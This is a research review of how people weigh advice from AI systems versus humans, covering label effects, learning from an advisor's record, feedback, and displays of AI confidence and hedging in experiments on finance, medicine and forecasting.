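Several reviews suggest that people are less favourable to AI when they have to act than when they only give an opinion. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. Li's results were similar for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) before adjustment for other differences between the studies. After adjustment, acceptance was 0.27 lower in studies of behaviour.

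The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, from people who have to decide whether to accept it. Bystanders showed no significant preference for human or AI content, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human ones but were less likely to adopt them. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

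Some bystanders do respond to labels, however. The experiment in *Trustworthy FinAInce* randomly assigned people to see financial advice with correct source labels, wrong labels or none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of comparison, people rated the overall quality of AI-written advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it was labelled "Expert" than when it had no label. Relabelling made comparatively little difference to ratings of advice from real experts. Since the comparison is with unlabelled advice, the higher rating for AI-written advice may reflect the prestige of the word "expert" more than any penalty for AI.

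These reviews do not establish that people follow AI advice less than their opinions suggest, because "behaviour" in them often means something other than following advice. Li and colleagues, for instance, define behavioural acceptance as the decision to use AI and the first use of it. A person who has already read the AI's recommendation is instead deciding how far to move toward it.

People can follow AI advice more often than human advice and still prefer a human advisor. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with money at stake. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their advisor, most chose the professional. Merkle attributes this to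 people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the AI label, because ChatGPT's recommendations may simply have looked better.

A smaller study of financial decisions, reported in a conference poster (Musso, 2023), similarly found a slight overall preference for human advisors but no difference in how much people used human and AI advice. Preference studies can therefore help predict who will consult an AI, but they are a poor guide to how much weight people will give its advice once they have seen it.

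### The task and the recommendation

People's views of AI also depend on how they see the task. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In a short article for marketers, *Let the Machine Decide*, they explain that consumers often expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

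How subjective a task seems can change. Castelo and colleagues ran four online experiments with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000. In one study, described in Boston University's summary, Facebook advertisements offered dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked when the advertisement claimed that objective, quantifiable data are the best way to choose a date. A click shows interest in the advice but doesn't show that anyone would follow it.

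Logg's dating experiment seems to contradict this, because the algorithm label raised the weight people gave to advice even though choosing a partner is highly subjective. But participants were predicting a stranger's ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, and the numbers may have made the task feel more like a calculation. They were also comparing the algorithm with 48 strangers, whereas in earlier studies that Logg and colleagues mention, people relied on friends over algorithms for recommendations of books, films and jokes.

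Qin's team also tested whether preference for AI depends on how much logical reasoning and emotion a decision involves, but this explained less than their own idea. They had 13 people rate 93 decisions on both qualities. Neither rating predicted when people would prefer AI, whether the team used the two together or paired one of them with perceived capability or the need for personal treatment.

Even within a single domain, the response to AI advice can depend on what the AI recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* describes four studies of professional investment experts. Their evaluations shifted significantly when an AI advised against an investment, but not when it advised in favour. The experts believed that an AI could find a disqualifying fact in the explicit information, but that recognising a good investment also took tacit knowledge, which they thought AI lacked. A recommendation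 to invest prompted them to reassess the investment using their own tacit criteria, and they often came to a different conclusion. Human advice did not produce the same asymmetry.

The experts are right to give the AI's positive recommendations less weight if these are less reliable than its negative ones. If both are equally reliable, the experts will reject too many good investments. The studies show only what experts believe about the AI's abilities, so they don't settle the question.

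Labelling a statement as AI also affects the public's trust in some statements but not others. The investor-education foundation of FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, ran an experiment in which 1,033 adults judged four financial statements. Half read that each statement came from AI, and half that it came from a financial professional. According to the foundation's *The machines are coming (with personal finance information). Do we trust them?* (2024), 65% trusted a claim about buying a home when it was attributed to a professional, and 57% when it was attributed to AI. For a forecast that stocks would beat bonds by 18–23%, the figures were 33% and 34%. The experiment measured only stated trust, and the statements differed in too many ways to show why the label made a difference for one and not the other.

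Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, could check whether people followed good advice more than bad. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index but had different fees, so one would pay more than the other whatever the market did. The researchers instructed a chatbot to promote one of the two, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

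A chatbot that participants believed came from their bank had more influence than human advisors who earned a commission for promoting a fund. It raised the share of right choices by 9.9 percentage points more than the human advisors did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. People therefore deferred more to the chatbot, but it didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The difference isn't a label effect, because the chatbot and the humans wrote their own messages. The researchers' analysis of the transcripts suggests that the chatbot argued more persuasively. Labelling it as a bank's chatbot, and telling people that the bank would profit if they followed its advice, made no detectable difference to its influence.

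*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank. According to Greubel and colleagues' summary, customers can become more willing to follow AI-generated advice when a human advisor is also involved.

A pension experiment measured more precisely how far people follow AI advice on questions with no single right answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their portfolio. The cautious recommendation put 40% of the money into low-risk products, and the aggressive one put 30% into a single very high-risk fund.

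The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. After receiving advice, the two groups' portfolios differed by an average of 0.37, or about 37% of the difference between the recommendations. Most people (81%) revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved about halfway toward the advice. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

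Afterwards, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio offered both higher returns and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who held this belief mistakenly changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change was in the direction the AI recommended. The study can't show that the belief caused this difference, because the researchers asked about it only after people had made their final choices.

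Nobody in this experiment received advice from a human, so it can't show whether the AI label raised or lowered deference. Still, the 37% matches the average that the meta-analysis of the weight of advice found for advisors whose description suggested neither high nor low quality. The two measures aren't identical, but the match doesn't suggest that people are especially resistant to AI advice.

### Why the results differ

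How people appear to respond to AI advice depends partly on what a researcher measures. Merkle's results suggest that a woman who wants to invest her savings will probably pick a human professional if asked to choose an advisor. But once she has read an AI's recommendation, she will probably adjust her plan part of the way toward it, perhaps as far as she would for a person's.

How much weight someone gives AI advice also depends on the alternative and the subject. She is likely to prefer the AI's advice to an anonymous stranger's, but less likely to prefer it to her own plan. She may welcome an AI's forecast of interest rates but want a person's advice on whether to retire early to care for her father, because that question seems to depend on circumstances that an AI would miss.

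To judge from a label effect whether people give AI advice the right weight, we need to know how accurate the advisors are. A patient who gives more weight to a doctor than to an AI is making a mistake if the AI is at least as accurate, but she may be right if the doctor is better. Even when the advice is identical, the label can be evidence of its likely quality. In Logg's photograph experiment, relying more on the advice improved people's guesses because the advice was only a pound off. If it had been 60 pounds off, the same label effect would probably have made their guesses worse.

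Logg and colleagues ran another experiment in which the right weights were known. They told some of the 671 participants that their advice was the guess of one person drawn at random from a pool of 314, and told the rest that it was an algorithm's estimate based on all 314 guesses. One random person's guess is on average as good as the participant's own, so it should get a weight of about 0.5. An average of 314 guesses should get a weight close to 1, at least if people's errors are mostly independent. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but the gap should have been about 0.5. They underweighted the algorithm by about 0.66 and the person by about 0.26.

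## Do people learn from an AI's track record?

Participants in most of the label experiments knew little about their advisor beyond what the researchers called it. People who use an AI regularly also see some of its results, and could use this record to decide how much weight its advice deserves. They learn from the record when someone tells them the right answers, though they sometimes draw the wrong conclusion. When nobody tells them, they seem to learn very little.

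### Watching a better forecaster make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read about real past applicants, including their test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted the percentile each had reached among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same kind of information.

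The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how they turned out, another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and the control group did neither. Everyone then got ten new applicants and could earn a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. They had to choose in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

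The model was the better choice for every group. It would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But the two groups that had seen the model's results chose it significantly less often than the two groups that hadn't. This was true even of participants who had seen the model outperform their own forecasts.

Afterwards, participants estimated how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles. The last row of the table shows the true rates, which follow from the average earnings.

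| What participants had seen | Their estimate for the model | Their estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| True rate | 18% | 14% |

People who had not seen the model's results expected far too much of it. Those who had seen them gave lower, more accurate estimates, so in one sense they had learned from its record. But their pay depended on how the model compared with them, and the model was better. Participants who saw both the model's results and their own even believed on average that the model was better (37% against 32%), yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

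One reason is that people judged the model more harshly for its mistakes than they judged the human. Dietvorst and colleagues ran four experiments that varied whose results participants saw. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four. Seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger errors. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human.

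Participants also said that humans are better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. People who believe this may expect to outgrow their own errors while the model keeps making the same ones. That was a poor reason to rely on their own forecasts here, because they got no feedback during the ten forecasts that counted and had little chance to improve.

The results don't fit the idea that people reject algorithms because they want perfect forecasts. In another of the experiments, 1,036 people did the airline-passenger task that Logg and colleagues later reused, and the model's average error was about half of theirs. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a forecast exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its results chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

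In all of these experiments, people made an all-or-nothing choice of forecaster. The same team reported in 2018 that people use imperfect algorithms more readily if they can adjust the forecasts.

### Which mistakes put people off?

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (2026), found that blatant mistakes put people off an advisor more than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot. They define a mistake as blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it. The result held for both a predictive model and a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT).

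Participants in those two experiments also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. This qualifies Dietvorst and colleagues' conclusion that people abandon algorithms more quickly than humans for the same mistake. In most of their experiments, the human was the participant herself. Seeing human errors lowered confidence in the human in only one experiment, which was also the only one that used someone else's forecasts. Some of the apparent bias against algorithms may therefore be leniency toward oneself.

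It can be reasonable to react strongly to a blatant mistake. If a program predicts that California will have fewer airline passengers than Wyoming, it probably has a fault that will affect its other answers too. But someone who reviews each piece of advice before acting on it will catch blatant mistakes anyway. Mistakes that are hard to spot will do more harm, and because they go unnoticed, the advisor's record will look better than it is.

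*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people mind more when an AI fails at something easy. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The auction's rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

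Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected a larger difference, partly because people in earlier work judged a model less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy.

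The bids changed much less than the tool's record did. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents, and a 50% chance is worth 25 cents, so people who took the record at face value would have lowered their bids by 20 cents instead of 6. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, and doubts about their own ability could explain why the bids were low overall, but not why they fell so little. Someone who always bid 60% of what the chance was worth would have lowered their bid by 12 cents, from 27 to 15. A better explanation is that ten examples are not many, so people who already had a firm view of AI tools were right to adjust it only partly.

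### Learning with and without feedback

In these experiments, participants could always see whether the AI had succeeded. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they can't. Participants answered 30 difficult questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

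The advisor was usually a chatbot, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

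The table shows how many people adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. Dashes mark combinations that the researchers didn't test.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
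| 3: Hint without argument | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: Hint without argument | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest test of feedback because the researchers randomly chose who received it. With feedback, 67% followed a chatbot that had been right four times and 21% followed one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

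Everyone who switched in that experiment made a mistake, because the researchers had chosen a question that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. This counts as overreliance, but switching was a sensible bet for a participant whose advisor had been right all four times before. If she began with no idea how accurate the advisor was, a standard formula (Laplace's rule of succession) puts the chance of a fifth right answer at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%. She had also learned from the feedback that two of her own four confident answers were wrong. If the advisor had instead been wrong all four times, the same formula gives a 17% chance, so she should have kept her own answer.

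Feedback therefore brought people's deference closer to the advisor's overall reliability. It didn't help them notice when a good advisor was wrong in a particular case, which calibrated deference also requires.

Feedback worked less well when people were unsure of themselves. The first experiment used the question on which each participant was least confident, and 61% still followed a chatbot that had just been wrong all four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants had noticed that the chatbot was bad, rating its reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

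People without feedback also had some ability to tell good advice from bad. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, they adopted the chatbot's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had heard only wrong answers were just as willing to follow the chatbot in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

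People were better at telling right advice from wrong when they were more confident in their own first answer. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimate that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer from the chatbot than a wrong one. For people who were 50% confident, the gap was about 1 point. People presumably ask an AI mostly about things they are unsure of, where they would be worst at spotting its mistakes.

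Jones and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which people could sometimes learn which human advisors gave good advice without feedback. One clue is how often the advisor agrees with them. Someone who answers 70% of two-choice questions correctly will agree with an independent advisor 62% of the time if the advisor is right 80% of the time, but only 50% of the time if the advisor is guessing. The new experiments removed this clue by making every advisor agree with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations. People do have this clue in ordinary use, but it is weak over a handful of questions and misleads those who make the same mistakes as the AI.

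Trust in the chatbot seems to start high and fall when people learn of its errors. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants adopted its answer the first time it disagreed with them, before it had any record. After four right answers, the share was 90%, not a significant increase. A user who never hears about errors has no reason to lose that initial trust.

### Hints and human advisors

Some participants in the third experiment got a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. Far fewer people followed the hints than followed the chatbot, but when there was feedback, a good record had a similar effect on both. This suggests that people mostly learn how often the advice is right, and that the chatbot's arguments make its advice more persuasive regardless of its record.

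In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either a chatbot or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65%. A perfect record also made much more difference for the chatbot than for the human. In the fifth conversation, 90% of people followed a chatbot that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%.

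The researchers called both the chatbot and the human "an advisor", so the label doesn't explain the difference, though nearly everyone who talked to the chatbot guessed what it was. The difference may come from the quality of the explanations, since people may not give an advisor much credit for a right answer supported by a poor reason. The human advisors were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

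The experiments are a limited guide to everyday use. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for being right. The first three experiments used students at a single university. The researchers also told the advisors what to argue, so the errors were deliberate, though participants couldn't tell. In the first experiment, those who talked to the consistently wrong chatbot thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been instructed to mislead them.

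### A record watched and a figure told

People can also learn about an AI's reliability by reading an accuracy figure. In *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) ran a judge-advisor experiment with advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants used advice from all three more when they were told the advisor's accuracy, and they gave more weight to the more accurate advisors. They expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but didn't give those systems' advice extra weight without evidence of this.

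The effect may be smaller for algorithms. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that a high but imperfect accuracy rate did less to increase reliance on an algorithm than on a human, especially in decisions about financial reporting. They attribute this to people penalising algorithms more than humans for errors. If they are right, an accuracy rate alone can remind people that the algorithm sometimes fails.

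Stating an AI's accuracy can also make people defer to it when they shouldn't. In an experiment on spotting deception, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that stating a machine's accuracy increased people's trust in its predictions even when the figure was 50%. Participants seem to have taken any stated number as a good sign. Explaining the figure as a frequency, such as "right five times in ten", almost entirely removed the effect. This remedy is simple, but the experiment covers only one task.

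*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes earlier research in which people placed more trust in a system whose stated accuracy was high, but the effect was weaker once they had experienced lower accuracy in practice. Relying on experience in this way helps protect people from exaggerated claims, but it is less useful when the claim is true and the user has been unlucky, because a short record is a poor guide to accuracy.

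Suppose one AI is right 80% of the time and another 70%. If someone watches each answer ten questions, the worse one will do at least as well as the better one about 40% of the time. After a hundred questions each, that chance falls to about 6%. Few people will sit through a hundred answers and keep count, but a developer or an independent tester can do it for them. An honest figure from a large test on the same kind of question is therefore better evidence than most people's own experience.

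### Does an AI get credit for correcting an expert?

Patients and clients often see an AI's work only when a professional uses it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning a course schedule with a human advisor. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor missed it at first. An AI then caught the error, either when the advisor asked it to check or while monitoring the conversation. In others, the advisor found the error alone by consulting a rule book. The student always ended up with a valid schedule.

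Participants trusted the advisor less after an error and said they were less likely to use that advisor again. But they trusted the AI no more when it had caught a mistake than when there had been no mistake to catch. The study was too small to rule out a slight increase, and it measured trust, not deference. Participants may have been right not to trust the AI more, since one correct intervention is weak evidence of reliability. One mistake is also weak evidence that an advisor is unreliable, though, and it still lowered their trust.

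### When the record is missing or misleading

Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late or not at all. Jones and colleagues mention financial, dietary and career advice, where the results may take years and depend on many other things. Someone who follows an AI's suggestions for a job application and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the suggestions were bad. Some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. Participants in experiments on simulated drone strikes also made their decisions without learning whether they were right.

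Even when results arrive, they may cover only some of the decisions. A real admissions officer who rejects applicants on an AI's advice will find out how the admitted students did, but not how the rejected ones would have done. If the AI advises rejecting good candidates, its record will still look fine.

By the time the results are known, the AI may also have changed. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 for their first three experiments but had to switch to GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Someone who spent a year learning when to trust one version might have to start again with the next.

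An AI's record in one field can also be a poor guide to how it will do in another. Anthis and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard. They cite research showing that people who see an AI do one task are often bad at predicting how it will do on a different one. A human expert who can solve a hard problem can usually solve easier ones in the same field, but it is less safe to assume this of an AI.

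Even within a single profession, an AI's record on one task may not be a good guide to its performance on another. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, so a physicist would have good reason to defer to it on similar calculations. But Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, current systems are not good at choosing which problems are worth solving. If the physicist let the system choose her next project because of its score, she would be relying on its record on a different task.

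The same test shows that feedback can be wrong. The researchers at first thought GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems. When they rechecked these with the experts who had supplied them, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected the errors, the AI's answer turned out to be right in every case.

Errors in the answer key matter more as AI gets better. Imagine a key that is right 94% of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's:

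| AI's true accuracy | Answers marked wrong, out of 100 | Of these, answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 | 4 |
| 98% | 8 | 6 |

Nearly all of the weaker AI's answers that are marked wrong are in fact wrong, so a user can safely learn from the marks. But about three quarters of the stronger AI's apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key. A user who loses confidence after each apparent mistake would end up trusting the stronger AI less, mostly because of answers it got right.

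If researchers check only the answers where an AI disagrees with an expert's answer key, they will also miss any errors the two share. Some of the physicists in *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely than if they had worked without AI.

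## Does it help when the AI says how uncertain it is?

If an AI states its confidence in each answer, people could use that to tell which answers to doubt, but only if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An overall accuracy figure can't help with this because it describes the answers as a group.

In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Suppose the AI marks half its answers "confident" and half "unsure", and the person follows the confident ones and keeps her own answer on the rest. The table shows how she would do with three AIs that are each right 80% of the time overall.

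| AI's labels | AI right when "confident" | AI right when "unsure" | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 95% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Weakly informative | 85% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Uninformative | 80% | 80% | 75% |

If she ignored the labels and always followed the AI, she would be right 80% of the time, so only the informative labels help her. The weakly informative ones lower her accuracy because even the AI's unsure answers are more accurate than her own. A colleague who is right 78% of the time would benefit from them, reaching 81.5% accuracy under the same rule.

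The general rule in *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) is to follow the AI when, given its stated confidence, it is more likely to be right than you are.

An AI's stated confidence can be accurate on average without helping users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. One that attached "80%" to every answer could be calibrated and still give users no help in choosing between them. Another that stated 99% whenever it was right and 90% whenever it was wrong would be badly overconfident, but a user who had worked out the pattern could spot every mistake.

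### Varying only the confidence

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's pick and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could change their answer. Each person did this 100 times and was shown the right answer each time.

The researchers measured how informative the confidence scores were using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

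| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's accuracy stayed at 66%, more informative confidence led to better final answers. The AI in the last row was right less often, but people did as well with it as with the best of the others because they could tell when to ignore it. The trend is clear, although each group had only 21 to 23 people.

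Current language models probably fall in the middle of this table. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUC values for factual questions and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In the dot experiment, raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.76 added only about 2 points to people's final accuracy.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from its internal probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that the ratings have more to do with how committed a model is to an answer than with whether the answer is right.

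People in the dot experiment also had 100 chances to learn what the confidence scores meant. Without such practice, people may not notice that the scores are misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants trusted an overconfident or underconfident AI about as much as a well-calibrated one. They accepted too much bad advice from the overconfident AI and rejected too much good advice from the underconfident one. Both kinds of miscalibration reduced how much the AI's help improved their accuracy.

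### Percentages and ranges

Showing an AI's confidence as a percentage can change how often people follow its advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and their decisions were no better overall.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty with not showing it. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a prewritten answer from a language model. Four of the answers were right. One group saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, another a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third the answer with uncertain words highlighted. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

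| Display | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

None of the displays measurably improved discrimination or accuracy. Highlighting made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. With step-by-step scores, people checked less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and did fewer web searches.

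It isn't clear whether people used the scores badly or the scores themselves were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't choose answers based on how good their uncertainty scores were, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. Highlighting has a further problem because it shows the model's uncertainty about which word to use, which can be high even when the sentence is certainly true. For example, a model might assign similar probabilities to "doctor" and "physician".

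People notice how certain an AI says it is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 on a 7-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty made no difference to their confidence.

For numerical estimates, an AI can give a range. Suppose the hospital planner's AI gives ranges that contain the true number of patients 95% of the time, so they extend about two typical errors in each direction. A range of "110 to 130 patients" then implies a typical error of 5, and "80 to 160" a typical error of 20. Since her own typical error is 10, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If the two cases are equally common, adjusting the weight this way gives her a typical error of 7.1 overall, compared with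 8.2 for the best fixed weight.

A range that is too narrow can be worse than giving no range. If the AI gives the narrow range when its typical error is actually 20, she will give its advice a weight of 0.8 and her typical error will be 16, much larger than if she had ignored the advice.

People also have to understand the range. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, note that even experts often misread numerical and visual displays of uncertainty. But they also describe a house valuation study in which a chart of the AI's uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically.

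### What readers infer from an AI's prose

Words express uncertainty less precisely than numbers but, according to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), often feel more natural and intuitive. People usually have to rely on words, since chatbots rarely attach a confidence score to an answer. But the wording can be a poor guide to how reliable an answer is. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes it as an established finding that language models tend to make assertive statements where the evidence calls for a hedge or no answer.

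In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about a model's uncertainty is lost between the model and the people reading its answers. For each question, they recorded the probability the model internally assigned to its answer being right. They then showed people the answer and the model's explanation, but not this probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

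The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model and question type. The readers' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

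Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write more confidently than their internal probabilities warrant. Developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Also, once a model has produced an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses where the two matched, such as those where a reader saw "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. In these cases, readers were better at telling which answers were right, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

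This happened because most participants knew little about the subjects. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people only if they have a better answer or can find one.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other groups saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that exactly half of these answers were right. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

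| Group | Agreed with AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy. The effects of general hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. (The 58.4% for people without AI is how often they happened to reach the same answer.)

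The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't have used them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges seem to have worked partly by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people used their own web searches for 34% of their answers when the AI hedged, compared with 23% when it didn't.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also looked at right and wrong advice separately. The next table shows the share of people whose final answer matched the AI's.

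| Wording | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| General group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| General group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

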